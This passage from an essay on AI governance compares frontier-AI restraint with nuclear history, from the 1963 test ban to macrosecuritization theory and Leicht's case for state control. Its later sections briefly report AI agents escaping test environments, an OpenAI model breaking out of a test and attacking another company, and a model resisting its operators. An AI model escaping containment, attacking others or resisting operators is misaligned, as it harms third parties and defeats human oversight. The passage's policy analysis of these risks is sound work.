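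However, Legro's cases concern the use of weapons that already existed, and both countries kept making and improving gas throughout the war. For AI, his finding gives some reason to expect limits on use but very little to expect a limit on development.

### The price of the 1963 test ban

The hydrogen bomb eventually led to a limit that the Joint Chiefs accepted. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The government could not keep the fallout secret, and public fear of it made a test ban a serious political cause.

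In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Joint Chiefs had opposed a complete ban earlier that year. They supported the partial one when it came before the Senate, but only with four safeguards:

1. The United States would conduct an aggressive program of underground tests.
2. It would maintain modern weapons laboratories, so that good scientists would stay.
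3. It would remain ready to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly.
4. It would improve its means of detecting Soviet violations.

President John F. Kennedy accepted the conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. The safeguards gave the services something in return for their consent and reduced what they would lose if Moscow cheated.

They also ensured that the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The ban protected people from fallout while both countries went on designing new weapons. A limit on AI that left a similar alternative open could also do little to slow development, which was one of Kaplan's objections to a cap on perplexity.

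### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Militaries found restraint easier when they saw little value in what they gave up, when their culture was already against it, when they got something in return, and when they could check on the other side. The United States met the first condition when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, because its nuclear forces already provided a stronger deterrent.

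No single condition seems to be sufficient. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee offered more atomic bombs and better tactical ones as compensation for forgoing the hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners believed they could detect a Soviet test. Neither was enough, because the chiefs could not accept an enemy having the hydrogen bomb when they did not. By 1963 both sides had it, so a ban on testing in the open did not leave either without it. This suggests that rivals can more easily agree to limit something both have than to forgo something either might get first, such as superintelligence.

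| Condition | How far it holds for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Low military value | Hardly at all. Armed forces expect large gains and already use the models widely. |
| Aversion in military culture | Partly. Officers dislike systems they cannot predict, but their leaders reward speed. |
| Compensation | Possible, though no government has worked out an offer. |
| Means of checking | Partly. Governments can find large data centers more easily than they can tell what the chips inside are doing. |

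Compensation may be the most neglected of these. To get its generals to accept a limit on the pace of AI development, a government could adapt the safeguards of 1963. It could promise continued work below the limit, money to keep researchers in place, chips held ready in case the agreement collapsed, and more intelligence on Chinese laboratories. In the two-state illustration, keeping researchers and chips in reserve would reduce what a state loses when its rival cheats, so the state could hold back even if it trusted the rival less.

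The third safeguard would make the agreement acceptable but also less stable. A laboratory that keeps its chips and staff ready for a large training run might be only months from a much more capable model, whereas a laboratory that can resume nuclear tests in a few months still needs years to build a new arsenal. If both countries kept their AI laboratories this ready, each would have less warning of the other's breakout.

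### A danger to humanity and a danger to the nation

The two sides of the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb disagreed about who was in danger. The General Advisory Committee's majority wrote of "extreme dangers to mankind", and Fermi and Rabi of a danger to humanity as a whole, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote about the position of the United States. The same bomb could threaten both humanity and the country, but an official worried mainly about humanity will probably try to prevent it from being built, while one worried mainly about the country will want to get it first.

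Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver extended the theory of securitization to cover such cases in a 2009 article, *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations*. Macrosecuritization presents something as a threat to a group larger than one state, such as a civilization or all of humanity. If it succeeds, governments come to see many of their smaller security concerns, including local quarrels, as part of the larger struggle.

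A security claim made on behalf of all humanity need not produce cooperation. One of Buzan and Wæver's main examples is the Cold War, in which each camp claimed to defend a way of life for all mankind against the other. That conflict shaped security policy around the world for forty years and led to the buildup of vast nuclear arsenals. Restraint requires the great powers to agree on a danger other than each other.

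In his 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears concludes that the great powers usually fail to treat dangers to humanity as security threats that call for exceptional joint action. His cases include the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945, biological weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and AI. He argues that rivalry is the main obstacle, because leaders who fear another great power treat a danger to everyone as a question of national security and then judge each proposal by what it would do for the rival.

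The attempt to control atomic energy shows how this happened. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency own and run every dangerous facility, from uranium mines to reactors. Arneson, who worked on the plan at the United Nations, recalled that Canada's General Andrew McNaughton first thought nations could keep their own mines. After about three weeks chairing the committee on mining, he decided that the agency had to own those too, because otherwise a state could start hiding material at the mine. The more seriously the negotiators took the danger of cheating, the more intrusive their plan became, and the Soviet Union refused anything that opened its territory. Arneson cited Nikita Khrushchev's later admission that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb at the time.

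Sears's explanation is weakened by the fact that some of the successes happened during a great power rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the ozone treaty of 1987. But they were agreeing to give up things of modest value, a weapon that generals did not much want and chemicals for which industry was finding substitutes. Agreement on climate change has been harder, even between friendly governments, because fossil fuels are worth so much. The value of what states must give up may therefore explain as much as rivalry does, and there are too few cases to separate the two. For AI, it hardly matters which is more important, because the rivalry is intense and states would have to give up something of great value.

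A state can also publicly accept limits without following them. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Its leaders had publicly agreed with other states that such weapons endangered all mankind, and the treaty had no inspectors to detect the program.

Some scholars worry instead that macrosecuritization might work too well. If a minister convinces the public that AI threatens everyone, the public may accept secrecy and special powers that no ordinary threat could justify. The minister could use these to stop dangerous projects or to take them over.

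### State control as an alternative to limits

An agency that considers AI dangerous in other people's hands can restrict what companies, customers and foreign governments may have while keeping the strongest systems for the state, so it does not have to choose between racing and restraint. Officials can support this policy even if they accept only the first of the four judgments, and even that one can stay vague. They do not have to believe that their own country's projects could cause the disaster.

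In *Locked Down* (2026), Leicht expects the United States to move this way. He argues that states have absorbed powerful technologies before, from tanks to surveillance, and that officials will not tolerate a future in which anyone can run a model able to help make a pathogen. He expects each restriction to address a reasonable concern. Users could train away the safeguards of a published model, and rivals could copy a model from its answers if a company sells access to it. Companies can only reply that such things are unlikely or would take time, which Leicht thinks will not satisfy intelligence officers.

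Leicht describes the process in stages. At first officials have no clear legal authority, but developers consult them because they fear something worse. He places the United States in this stage in 2026, and reports that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to its restricted Mythos model and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 series for a while. Next, officials use purchasing rules and quiet pressure on the companies that host open models, and the National Security Agency, which sees new models early, begins to delay them routinely. In the last stage a president could use existing export and defense production laws to turn a private laboratory into something close to a government body.

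He also thinks this arrangement could last, unlike attempts to control printing or encryption. Frontier AI needs expensive chips and large data centers, which a government can find. The laboratories depend on the government's goodwill, and the government depends on them for its strategic lead. The state could also use its best AI to watch other developers, monitor the chips and stay ahead of anyone catching up.

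That last point is why state control need not slow development. Others will catch up as methods improve, so a government that wants to remain far ahead has to keep developing, especially if it relies on its lead for safety. It could therefore restrict everyone else's access while developing as fast as possible in its own program. Chinese developers are a further problem for Leicht's argument, since an American lockdown does not bind them. If they are only months behind, American officials would be protecting a short lead and would have even more reason to hurry.

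The decision to build the hydrogen bomb followed this pattern. The Joint Chiefs wanted any decision on it classified at the highest level. When Truman ordered the bomb built, he also told officials not to release further information without his approval. The General Advisory Committee had instead recommended declassifying enough for a public statement, and the three commissioners who opposed the bomb wanted the president to explain the matter to the country. After the decision, secrecy made it harder for anyone outside the government to reopen the question.

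### Whether secrecy makes loss of control less likely

Secrecy has some advantages for safety. A model that nobody can steal will not end up with a careless developer. A guarded facility with no internet connection would be harder for an AI agent to escape from than the test environments that failed in 2026. If the state closed or absorbed most private projects, fewer teams would run dangerous experiments, and they would face less commercial pressure to rush.

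Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. Replacing them with a single state project would reduce the overall risk unless secrecy made that project nearly five times as dangerous as one of the laboratories. If a rival government responded with its own secret project, each project's risk would have to stay below about 7 percent for the total to remain under 14 percent. A merger could therefore reduce the danger even if the merged project were somewhat more careless, but much of that benefit would disappear if it led to a second project abroad. The actual risks are not independent, because laboratories use similar methods and could make the same mistake, so having fewer laboratories would reduce the danger by less than this example suggests.

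Leicht expects centralization to harm safety. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked another company, two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, got the job of investigating. He thinks many people who worry about AI would feel much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency without the right expertise had done it. He also fears that outsiders who want to warn officials about a future model will find that everyone is in a classified meeting.

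The history of nuclear power partly supports him. In 1983 Soviet engineers discovered that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. The operating instructions at Chernobyl still contained no warning about this in April 1986, when the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button seconds before the reactor exploded. Secrecy was only one of several causes, but people in an open industry would have had more chances to learn of the flaw and complain about it.

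Secrecy protects least against a loss of control during training or internal use. A ban on public release does not remove that danger, and may increase it if the state gives its strongest model to a few trusted teams and lets that model work on its successor. An agency would also have strong reasons to use such a model for code-breaking or cyberattacks, where success depends on acting quickly and secretly in other people's systems.

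Secret state control could also alarm a rival. If the United States moved its best AI into classified facilities, Chinese intelligence would see companies fall silent and electricity use rise, and would probably assume the worst. A state in a trust dilemma needs some confidence that the other side is holding back before it will do the same, and a secret project destroys that confidence even if the people running it are careful.

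Leicht does not think anyone can stop the trend toward state control, so he looks for ways to divide power. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role beside the intelligence services, and Congress to pass a modest law soon instead of a sweeping one after a disaster. He also favors protection for whistleblowers and a body that could investigate AI incidents much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Above all, he favors outside evaluators, because if they test models better than the National Security Agency does, officials will find it harder to claim that only a secret agency can do the work.

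Evaluators would be less useful inside a classified program. An evaluator with a security clearance could tell the project's managers, and perhaps a congressional committee, that a model was resisting its operators, but could not warn the public or other laboratories. Any decision to halt would rest with officials who had taken over the project because they considered it vital to the nation.
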